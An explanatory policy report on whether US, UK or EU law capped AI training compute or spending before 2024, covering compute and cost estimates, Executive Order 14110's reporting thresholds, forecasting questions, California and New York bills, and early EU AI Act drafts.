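# Whether the US, UK or EU limited AI training compute or spending before 2024

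## Training compute, its cost, and what would count as a legal limit

Before 1 January 2024, no law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union limited the computing power or money a developer could put into training an AI model. No law made the size of a training run, by itself, a reason to stop it.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) for AI training, and in December 2023 the EU's negotiators agreed an AI Act with a threshold of 10²⁵. A developer could lawfully exceed either threshold but would take on some extra duties. Whether such a threshold counts as a limit depends on how we define a limit, and the definition is easier to follow with some idea of what an operation is and what it costs.

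### Counting operations

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts until its outputs improve. This process consists of arithmetic operations, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as "the total number of operations required to train an AI model". Most of the operations involve floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions, so training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

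The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means the number of operations a machine performs each second, while FLOP means a total number of operations. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week (604,800 seconds). A thousand would perform about 1.9 × 10²³, less than OpenAI needed to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model.

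A rule stated in FLOP applies to a training run, while a rule stated in FLOP/s applies to hardware. A FLOP/s rule doesn't limit the total amount of training, because a developer with half the chips can run them for twice as long. The laws of 2022 and 2023 use both units, and confusing them can lead a reader to mistake a hardware rule for a training cap.

Chips never reach their top speed in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of top speed they achieve is called utilization. According to *Compute-intensive models*, a public table from the database of the research institute Epoch AI, Nvidia trained its own Nemotron-4 340B model on up to 6,144 of its H100 chips, the successor to the A100, at 41–42% utilization. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by their top speed, the utilization and the length of the run.

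There is a second route, which needs no knowledge of the hardware. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and saw 15.6 trillion tokens, and 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵, the same figure that Meta published. (Llama 3.1 dates from 2024. It serves as the example because Meta released the inputs.)

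There is less agreement on what to include in the total. Developers usually pre-train a model once on a huge body of data, then fine-tune it on smaller and more selective data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They report that fine-tuning typically adds about 1% to the operations, and about 14% in the largest case they know of, apart from one small robotics model. Other companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring the total. A recital of the EU's Act instead counts everything the developer does to improve the model before release. A few per cent hardly matters for a reporting threshold when the compute used in the largest runs quadruples every year. Under a cap, whether fine-tuning counted would matter a great deal to a developer just below the limit.

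None of this would, in principle, have prevented legislators in 2023 from using compute as the unit for a cap on training. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and Heim and Koessler point out that an outsider such as a cloud provider can verify it without learning the developer's secrets.

### From operations to dollars

Reaching the American figure of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million on H100 chips at $2 per chip-hour. An H100 has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilization it delivers about 396 trillion. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 250 billion chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours. Thirty thousand H100s would need around fourteen weeks.

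The estimate depends on two assumptions, a price of $2 an hour and 40% utilization. At $4 an hour and 30% utilization, the same 10²⁶ operations would cost about $375 million. The European figure of 10²⁵ operations would cost a tenth as much under either set of assumptions, which is $14 million under the first set.

Training with more compute costs more money, so at any given moment a limit on one is roughly a limit on the other. Heim and Koessler see this as an advantage of regulating by compute, because a threshold in FLOP spares small developers, who cannot afford to reach it. But the price of compute changes over time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the computing a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. A spending cap of $140 million and a compute cap of 10²⁶ operations would start out equivalent,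 but on that assumption, after five years the spending cap would permit five times as much compute and the compute cap would cost a fifth as much to reach.

A legal limit on spending would also have to specify which costs count. Developers keep their chips after a training run, so Cottier and colleagues count only the value that the hardware loses during the run. Chips lose value as better ones appear. At the rate above, a chip loses about 32% of its value over a year of use (by the paper's linear approximation), so three months of training uses up about 8% of its value at the start. Adding the cost of electricity gives what they call the amortized cost, which is $40 million for GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023.

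Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost twenty times that, an estimated $800 million. Developing a model also takes compute beyond the final run, for failed attempts, small experiments, evaluation and fine-tuning. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and they put the hardware cost of GPT-4's whole development at $90 million. For the four models they studied in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29–49% of the total cost, and electricity only 2–6%.

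If a law had capped spending on a model at $100 million, whether GPT-4 complied would have depended on which costs counted. GPT-4 would have been under the cap if only the amortized cost of its final training run counted, over it if salaries and experiments were included, and at eight times the cap if the purchase price of the chips was used. The US, UK and EU did not have to choose among these measures because none of them enacted such a law.

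### The largest runs before 2024

OpenAI and Google do not disclose what their leading models cost to train (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, *Fortune*), so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The compute estimates come mostly from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a large public database of AI models. The two main sets of cost estimates are the amortized figures of Cottier and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI and Stanford University, and those in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* (2024), which price each run as if the developer had rented the chips from a cloud company. The rental figure for GPT-3 appears in *AI Trends in Depth*, a summary of the Stanford report by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

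| Model | Developer and release | Training compute | Amortized cost of final run | Cost at rental prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | under $4 million | $4.3 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini Ultra | Google DeepMind, December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $30 million | $191 million |

The "under $4 million" for GPT-3 is an upper bound, because Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for its entire development cost $4 million, and the final training run was part of that.

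GPT-3's compute is the most certain number in the table because OpenAI published the model's size. The other two are rough. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and the length of the run, with much less public information than it has for most models. Its database gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, which extends below the EU's figure of 10²⁵. The database also lists 25,000 A100s for the run, which can be used to check the estimate. At full speed, they would take 31 days to perform 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. At a third of full speed, they would take about three months, which is at least plausible for a training run.

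The estimate for Gemini Ultra is even less certain than the one for GPT-4. Epoch AI based it on guesses about Google's hardware and on the model's test scores, since models trained with more compute tend to do better on standard tests. When Epoch AI tried the test-score method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The database labels the estimates for both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as speculative.

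The two cost columns differ by a factor of six for Gemini Ultra, and they rank the two later models in opposite order. The rental cost is generally about twice the amortized cost, and Cottier and colleagues think it overstates what large developers pay, since these own their hardware or have private deals with a cloud company. Google is an extreme case because it trained Gemini Ultra on chips of its own design, which it has never sold. The chips therefore have no purchase price, and the $30 million figure rests on an estimate of what they cost to produce. Neither figure is reliable. For the largest runs of 2023, the evidence supports only a rough estimate of tens of millions of dollars, perhaps up to two hundred million.

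Two other models from that year also rank near the top of the list. Inflection AI, an American start-up, reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations for its Inflection-2, and Epoch AI estimates 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, from its test scores. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, a 2024 survey, still listed no model believed to be above the American figure of 10²⁶. Gemini Ultra was at about half that. So even if the executive order had been a cap, it would have stopped no training run known at the time. A cap at the European figure would probably have ruled out both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

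Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs grew by a factor of four to five a year. For notable models (widely cited, record-setting, historically important or heavily used), it found 4.1-fold annual growth between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Starting from GPT-3, growth of four to five times a year predicts a largest model of 1–3 × 10²⁵ by March 2023 and 4–8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023. The table's estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, respectively, fall within these ranges.

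The steady growth is what we would expect if no law limited training compute, though it does not prove there was none. Epoch AI found one slowdown at the frontier, around 2018, after which the training compute of the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year. It suggests that researchers had been using far less computing power than they could easily get, and that once they had caught up, further growth required large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, which does not involve regulation. The estimated date and size of the slowdown also depend on which models are included.

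Training costs rose by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, according to Cottier and colleagues. They rose more slowly than compute because each generation of chips does more computation per dollar, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in compute to higher spending. Compute and costs kept growing after 2023. Epoch AI's 2026 summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, ten times Gemini Ultra's total. A chart that the writer Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's data shows the cost of the most expensive run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is closer to doubling each year than to growing by a factor of 2.4.

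### Four conditions for a legal limit

For a rule to count as a legal limit on training before 2024, it has to meet all of these conditions:

- It was binding law, which a court or an agency could enforce against a developer who ignored it.
- It bound developers before 1 January 2024.
- It applied to developers training models at home, inside the jurisdiction that made the rule.
- It forbade training above some amount of compute or money, either outright or without an authority's permission.

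The date matters because negotiators can agree on a law's text months before a parliament adopts it, and the law can be in force for years before its duties apply. A developer deciding in December 2023 whether to start a training run had to obey only the duties that already applied.

Most of the disagreement is about the condition on forbidding. Licence requirements meet it, even generous ones, because training without a required licence is unlawful even if the authority has never refused anyone. Rules that only make a large run more expensive or tedious do not meet it. A company might well keep a model just under a threshold to avoid the paperwork, just as a small firm may stop hiring at 49 staff when a duty begins at 50. One could reasonably call that duty a limit in the economic sense, because it changes what the firm does, but it is not a legal cap of 49 employees.

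The condition also excludes prohibitions unrelated to quantity. A law against training on stolen medical records, for example, would apply to models of every size, and a developer with lawful data could still train at any scale.

Six kinds of rule come up repeatedly in the debates of 2023, and an invented example of each shows how the conditions sort them.

| Kind of rule | Invented example | Would it be a legal limit on training? |
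|---|---|---|
| Cap | No one may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. | Yes. |
| Licence requirement | No one may train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP without a licence from the AI regulator. | Yes, because training without permission is unlawful. |
| Compute threshold | A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP must test the model for dangerous abilities. | No. Going above the number is lawful. |
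| Reporting requirement | A developer must tell the ministry about any training run that costs over $50 million. | No. The run may go ahead. |
| Export control | No one may ship chips above a certain speed to Country X without a licence. | No. Developers at home can buy the same chips. |
| Voluntary promise | Five companies pledge not to train above 10²⁶ FLOP before 2025. | No. A company that breaks the pledge breaks no law. |

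Real rules mix these. A compute threshold nearly always comes with a duty, often to report. The threshold determines who is covered, and the duty determines what they must do. The export control in the table combines a licence requirement with a figure for computing speed, so it resembles a training limit more than most of the others do, but it restricts who may receive chips abroad and does not limit domestic training runs.

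Specialists distinguish thresholds from limits in much the same way. Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that identifies models deserving a closer look. Regulators then use tests of the models themselves to decide what precautions to require. Heim and Koessler argue that compute alone should generally not determine those precautions because it is a crude guide to risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute are harmless and some trained with little are not. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly calls a threshold a "regulatory trigger" for measures such as reporting and evaluations. The terms are sometimes used loosely. Heim and Koessler also write of models whose compute "passes a certain limit" and explain that such limits are called compute thresholds. Read alone, that sentence could suggest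 that the law forbade larger models, but the rest of the paper makes clear that it did not.

### What forecasters counted as a restriction

Forecasting sites offer another way to check what would count as a limit, because a question about whether a government will "restrict" AI training has to define the term, ideally in enough detail to prevent disputes. Several such questions from 2023 concern the United States and are no guide to British or European law. Manifold, a market that runs largely on play money, did list a wider question on whether any developed country would limit compute for AI training by 2026. Its traders at one stage put the chance at 21%, but that figure only reflects their bets.

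On the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity* covered limits on the capacity individuals or companies may have. Its deadline was the start of 2026, and it resolved No. Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, a market with the same wording, reproduces the question's background, which says that under US law as of May 2023, people and corporations could own and operate any amount of computing hardware. The background also allows that a restriction might come from worries about cryptography, cryptocurrency or the environment, unrelated to AI. Because the question is about capacity (FLOP/s) rather than total computation (FLOP), the No does not strictly exclude a law that capped training runs but left ownership of the machines unrestricted.

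On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in Washington for the government to license the training of large models. The next day, Metaculus opened the question *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023). The question includes California because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there and because the state tends to regulate such things more than others do. Its background section, which a Manifold question with the same title repeats, states that US law required no licence or permit before training a large model as of May 2023, and compares the idea to driving licences and building permits. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of such a requirement by the end of 2025 at 0.1%.

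Forecasting sites also had separate questions about reporting. Manifold's *Will the US require purchasers of large numbers of GPUs to report* adopted another Metaculus question, this one about tracking how buyers use GPUs, the type of chip to which the A100 and H100 belong. The people who wrote these questions probably did not regard a duty to report as a form of restriction, since they asked about the two separately. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* made the distinction explicit by excluding laws that merely required developers to report that a model existed or to take basic cybersecurity precautions. To count, a law had to require safety evaluations or licences, and a model that fell short had to face a possible ban on its training or release. The option for a law before 1 January 2025 resolved No.

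In December 2022, Metaculus opened an earlier question, *Will a member of the United States Congress introduce legislation* (2022), on whether any member would introduce a bill before 1 January 2024 to limit the use of large language models. It resolved No on 2 January 2024. Because the question was about use, it has no direct bearing on bills to restrict training.

The closest match to a training limit is Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training*, which took its cue from an open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its deadline was 1 January 2025, and a Yes required all of the following:

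- The commitment had to come from the US government, through an executive order signed by the President, an Act of Congress or a legally binding decision of a federal agency with authority over AI research.
- It had to define a "sufficiently large" training run by a specific threshold, such as a number of parameters, an amount of computation or a level of performance.
- It needed a start date, though not an end date.
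- It had to restrict such runs inside the United States. Permits that a developer must obtain beforehand would qualify, and so would penalties for carrying out a large run without meeting safety or governance requirements.

The question's criteria are easier to meet in most respects than the four conditions for a legal limit. The deadline was a year later, and a commitment was enough even if the government never carried it out. The penalties option would also cover a law that let developers train at any scale if they followed safety rules, which is neither a cap nor a licence requirement. The question may be narrower in one respect. Its examples of a threshold are all technical, so a cap on spending might not have qualified.

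The Manifold question resolved No. President Biden signed his order in October 2023, within the period the question covered, and it set a threshold in computing operations, so both the signatory and the type of threshold qualified. On the reading that fits the outcome, the order didn't count as a limit because it required developers above the threshold to report on their training but let them continue it. A Manifold resolution has no legal authority, and the text of the order is much better evidence.

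## The United States required reports above a threshold

Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) came closest of any American rule from 2023 to limiting AI training. Its numerical threshold only determined which companies had to report information to the government, and none had to report until late January 2024. The section dealt specifically with training and was backed by a federal statute with criminal penalties, unlike the voluntary promises the White House had obtained from leading developers that summer.

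### Who had to report, and what

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from two groups.

One group that had to report was companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed, or could easily be modified to perform, very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

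These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their ongoing and planned training, and how they protected the training process against physical and cyber threats
- who owned and who held the model's weights (the parameters that training produces), and how the company protected them
- the model's results in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

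The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-team testing. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. This covered only tests that "the company has conducted", so companies did not have to run any. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that companies also had to describe their security protections, but that the order did not require any particular ones.

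The other group included any company or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of linked machines that can work on one training run. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, whether or not they were training anything on it.

### The thresholds in chips and days

Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so a definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a planned run. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for the models and clusters subject to reporting, after consulting the defense, energy and intelligence authorities among others, and to update them regularly. Until it did, three interim thresholds applied. The last column below shows their rough equivalents in H100 chips, assuming 40% utilization for the two training runs, as in the earlier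 cost estimates.

| What the threshold covered | Interim threshold | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A model | More than 10²⁶ operations | 70 million chip-hours |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations | 70,000 chip-hours |
| A cluster in a single data centre, networked at over 100 gigabits a second | 10²⁰ operations a second, at theoretical maximum | About 100,000 chips |

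The order counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the duty by training with whole numbers.

A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, to reach 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical peak, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days, or in 29 days at 40% utilization. This was a very large cluster by 2023 standards. The 25,000 A100s that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4 had a combined top speed of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, less than 8% of the 10²⁰ threshold.

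The figure of 101,000 chips assumes 16-bit numbers, with which an H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise, it performs about twice as many, so about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold. The order did not specify which format to use.

A developer could cross the model threshold without crossing the cluster threshold. Thirty thousand H100s run at less than a third of the speed at which a cluster became reportable, yet they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about fourteen weeks. Their owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster. A company with 100,000 H100s would have had to report the cluster even if it used the chips only for small models.

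The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²³ operations costs about $140,000, and a hundred H100s could finish it in a month. GPT-3 used three times as much compute, but this threshold would not have applied to it because OpenAI trained it on ordinary text. A cap at 10²³ operations would have stopped projects that a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

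No known model of 2023 had reached the general threshold. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (2024), a January news article, cites a Congressional Research Service report that put the threshold slightly above GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is much further below the threshold, and even the top of its confidence interval is less than half the threshold.

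The same article wrongly gives the threshold as 10²⁶ operations *per second*, a speed that would require about 100 billion H100s. The order uses a speed only in its threshold for clusters.

In practice, the 10²⁶ threshold applied to the next generation of models. The order's interim threshold refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, but companies also had to report training they had only planned. A company planning its first run of that size could have argued that it had no such model yet. That reading makes little sense given the duty to report plans, and Commerce did not adopt it when it later drafted a permanent rule.

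### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Section 4.2(c) of the order dealt with foreign customers who rent chips from American cloud companies, and it worked differently from the reporting duty for domestic developers.

Within 90 days, the Secretary of Commerce had to *propose* regulations requiring American cloud providers to report to the department whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and disclose that the training run existed. Until Commerce chose its own criteria, a model counted if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster that met the 10²⁰ test. Both conditions had to hold, so a foreign developer who trained a model for fourteen weeks on 30,000 H100s would have stayed outside the interim definition.

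Many foreign customers buy American cloud services from local resellers. The order called for regulations requiring American providers to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report its own customers' training runs. This is the only prohibition in section 4.2 that concerns training runs, and it would not have limited how much computing a reseller could sell as long as it reported. Another provision gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules under which resellers would verify their foreign customers' identity.

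The proposed cloud reporting rule relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015. On 26 January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the department was "beginning the process", according to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*. Commerce published the proposal on 29 January. It had not yet set the technical criteria, which "may include" compute above a specified quantity, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. The proposal came after the end of 2023 and would not bind anyone until Commerce made it final. It concerned what cloud companies must tell the government about their customers, whereas the chip export rules could block a sale.

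### The Defense Production Act

For domestic developers, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President powers to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the President require reports from any person, inspect their records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. Congress added in 2003 that this power covers studies of what American industry can do. Earlier presidential and departmental delegations had given this authority to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that carried out the order's reporting requirement.

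BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, and that it expected them to need the most capable models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were building such models, and how safe and secure the models were. Officials would also use the information to decide "whether action is necessary to stimulate development", so BIS thought the reports might lead the government to encourage more training.

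Anyone who wilfully fails to make a required report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial compared with the cost of a $140 million training run, but prison is a serious penalty. The government can also ask a court to stop a violation of the Act or to enforce compliance. Since the violation is the failure to report, the natural remedy is an order to produce the report. The government might conceivably have asked a judge to halt the training until it received the report, but section 4.2 did not make the training itself unlawful.

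Section 4.2 also gave no official the power to approve or refuse a training run, and it set no level of danger at which a company had to stop. A company with alarming test results only had to report them under the section. Raimondo did not say in January 2024 what the government might do with the information.

Some members of Congress thought even a duty to report went too far. At a U.S. House hearing, a member who had introduced a bill on deepfake pornography objected that Congress had not authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and that the order had invoked emergency powers to do so anyway. This is a serious objection to the use of a defence statute. It challenges the President's authority to demand the information at all, so if it is right, the order bound developers even less than its text suggests. Congress had also not passed any of the licensing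 proposals before it.

### When the duty began

The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS issued a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

Raimondo described the survey that same day at an event at Stanford University's Hoover Institution but gave no start date. On 29 January, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that agencies had completed all of the order's 90-day actions and that companies "now must share" the information. The insurance magazine Carrier Management (2024) reported the next day that the administration "will start implementing" the requirement. These accounts leave some doubt about the exact day the duty took effect, but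 all the possible dates are in 2024.

There is no sign that Commerce had imposed any part of the duty by 31 December 2023. The BIS notice mentions no earlier survey or rule. On 3 January 2024, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) still described the reporting requirement as something the Secretary of Commerce had to mandate within the 90 days.

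The order was in force in 2023, but it bound the Secretary of Commerce, not developers. Although it contained interim thresholds from the day Biden signed it, these were also an instruction to the Secretary: until Commerce defines the technical conditions, "the Secretary shall require compliance" at the stated figures. A developer who finished a run of 10²⁶ operations in December 2023 would have had no reporting form and nobody to send a report to.

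### The case for calling it a limit

If Commerce had acted on the first day, the United States would arguably have had a compulsory rule, with prison as a possible penalty, for American developers who trained above a stated amount of compute. That rule would clearly have met three of the four conditions for a legal limit, because it would have been binding law, applied at home and started early enough.

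The argument fails on the remaining condition, that the rule must forbid something. Under the order, a developer could train a model using 10²⁶, 10²⁷ or any larger number of operations, and would break the law only by wilfully failing to report it.

A better argument is that companies may stay below the threshold to avoid the paperwork, or because they expect the government to act on what it learns. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Carrier Management that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release and that "companies need to meet that bar". A company hearing this might have expected more than paperwork. But section 4.2 sets no such bar, and the paperwork was light. For its later proposal, BIS estimated a total of 5,000 hours of work a year across all the companies involved, and thought at most 15 companies were above the thresholds.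 If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours, or eight weeks of one employee's time. It is hard to believe that this would deter a company from a training run that costs over $100 million. The known models of 2023 don't settle the matter, because none came close enough to the threshold to suggest that its developer had stopped just short of it.

People who wanted tighter control did not treat the order as a limit. *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* quotes Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, as saying in January 2024 that giant experiments were running with "effectively zero outside oversight or regulation". He welcomed the reporting duty as an important step but called for much more. Aguirre had reason to stress how little regulation there was, but he probably would not have said this if he believed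 the government had just capped training runs.

### The proposed regulation of September 2024

BIS drafted a permanent rule because the order called for ongoing information and a survey is a single request. It released the proposed rule on 9 September 2024, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The Federal Register published it two days later.

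Under the proposal, a company would email BIS each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would reply with questions about the company's training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the company had nothing to report in a later quarter, it would have to confirm that, and after seven such quarters in a row it could stop emailing. BIS would treat the answers as confidential.

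Under the proposal, a company planning a training run for August would mention it in its April email to BIS and answer BIS's questions in May. It could then begin the run in August whatever BIS thought of the answers, because the proposal had no waiting period or approval step.

BIS also cleared up several points that the order had left vague:

- Training would include fine-tuning as well as pre-training, so the operations from both would presumably count towards 10²⁶.
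- One multiplication followed by one addition would count as two operations, in line with industry practice. A developer who counted the pair as one would have reported half the compute.
- The speed of a cluster would exclude sparsity, a shortcut in which chips skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that it allows.
- The network speed that made a cluster reportable would rise from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, and the machines would no longer have to be in a single data centre.

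BIS left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. It kept the general threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which it wrote "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The reporting duty also covered plans, so it could apply even if no company exceeded a threshold, and BIS had received some plans by then. In October 2024, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reported that companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they had.

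### The revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it in section 2(ggg), among dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda being revoked.

Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but some sources attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179. They include Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and the OECD (2026), in its directory of AI policies. The OECD also dates Executive Order 14179 to 20 January, though Trump signed it on 23 January. The confusion is understandable, because the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) is the one that deals with AI, and its opening section says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". Further down, however, it refers to "the revoked Executive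 Order 14110", which shows that the revocation had already happened. Trump's March 2025 letter to the Speaker of the House, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), names Executive Order 14148 as the revoking order.

Executive Order 14179 told officials to review the actions agencies had taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. The OECD's entry incorrectly says it revoked all of those actions at once. Both of Commerce's proposed regulations, on quarterly reports and on foreign cloud customers, fell under this review. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which appeared after Biden's order was revoked, still calls them proposals and describes their fate as uncertain. The national emergency behind the cloud proposal remained in effect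 after the revocation, as Trump noted in his letter.

### California and New York

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in California, SB 1047, that applied to models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version that the legislature passed added a second condition, that the model's compute cost more than $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

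The $100 million figure helped determine which models the bill covered; it did not cap spending. A model also had to exceed 10²⁶ operations, so the cost test made the bill narrower. At $2 per chip-hour, a run just over 10²⁶ operations would have met both tests. Once the price fell below about $1.40, the same run would have cost too little for the bill to apply. At the rate of progress that Cottier and colleagues assume, the price would fall that far in a little over a year.

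SB 1047 would have required more of developers than Biden's order did. It would have prohibited them from training a covered model until they had safeguards in place, including a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Developers with these safeguards could have trained at any scale without anyone's permission. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. It has applied since 1 January 2026 and again sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, this time including later fine-tuning. Developers of frontier models must publish information about each model when they release it and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December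 2025, and its requirements are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires safety plans and incident reports from developers of the largest models, and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

Neither law forbids a training run because of its size or cost, or requires developers to ask permission before starting one. As of late 2026, no US federal or state law is known to cap the compute or money developers may put into training.

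## The European Union agreed a threshold that was not yet law

Late on 8 December 2023, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's national governments reached a political agreement on an AI Act with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for general-purpose AI models, a tenth of the American figure. Developers of models above the threshold would have extra duties, but none of these limited the size of a training run. Parliament and the governments still had to adopt the law, and the duties for these models did not apply until August 2025.

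### How compute entered the draft

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Following the pattern of European product-safety law, the proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for others that it classed as high-risk, which the Commission expected to be 5–15% of all applications. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early analysis of the December deal from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble, companies that supplied general models for others to build on would only have had to cooperate with the makers of the finished systems. The maker of a high-risk system would have had to document the computing resources used to train it.

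The Council, which represents the national governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its text extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI and left the details to a later act. A developer could avoid these requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of use. The Council's text had no compute threshold either.

Parliament, which had more time to react to ChatGPT, adopted a position on 14 June 2023 that put duties directly on developers of "foundation models", its term for large models trained on broad data. Whatever the model's size, its developer would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, involve independent experts, and document any remaining risks. Developers would also have had to register each model with details of its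 computing power and training time, and to follow standards for saving energy. The energy duty came closest in the drafts to restraining compute, since training uses a lot of electricity, but it concerned efficiency and would not have limited how long a developer could train a model.

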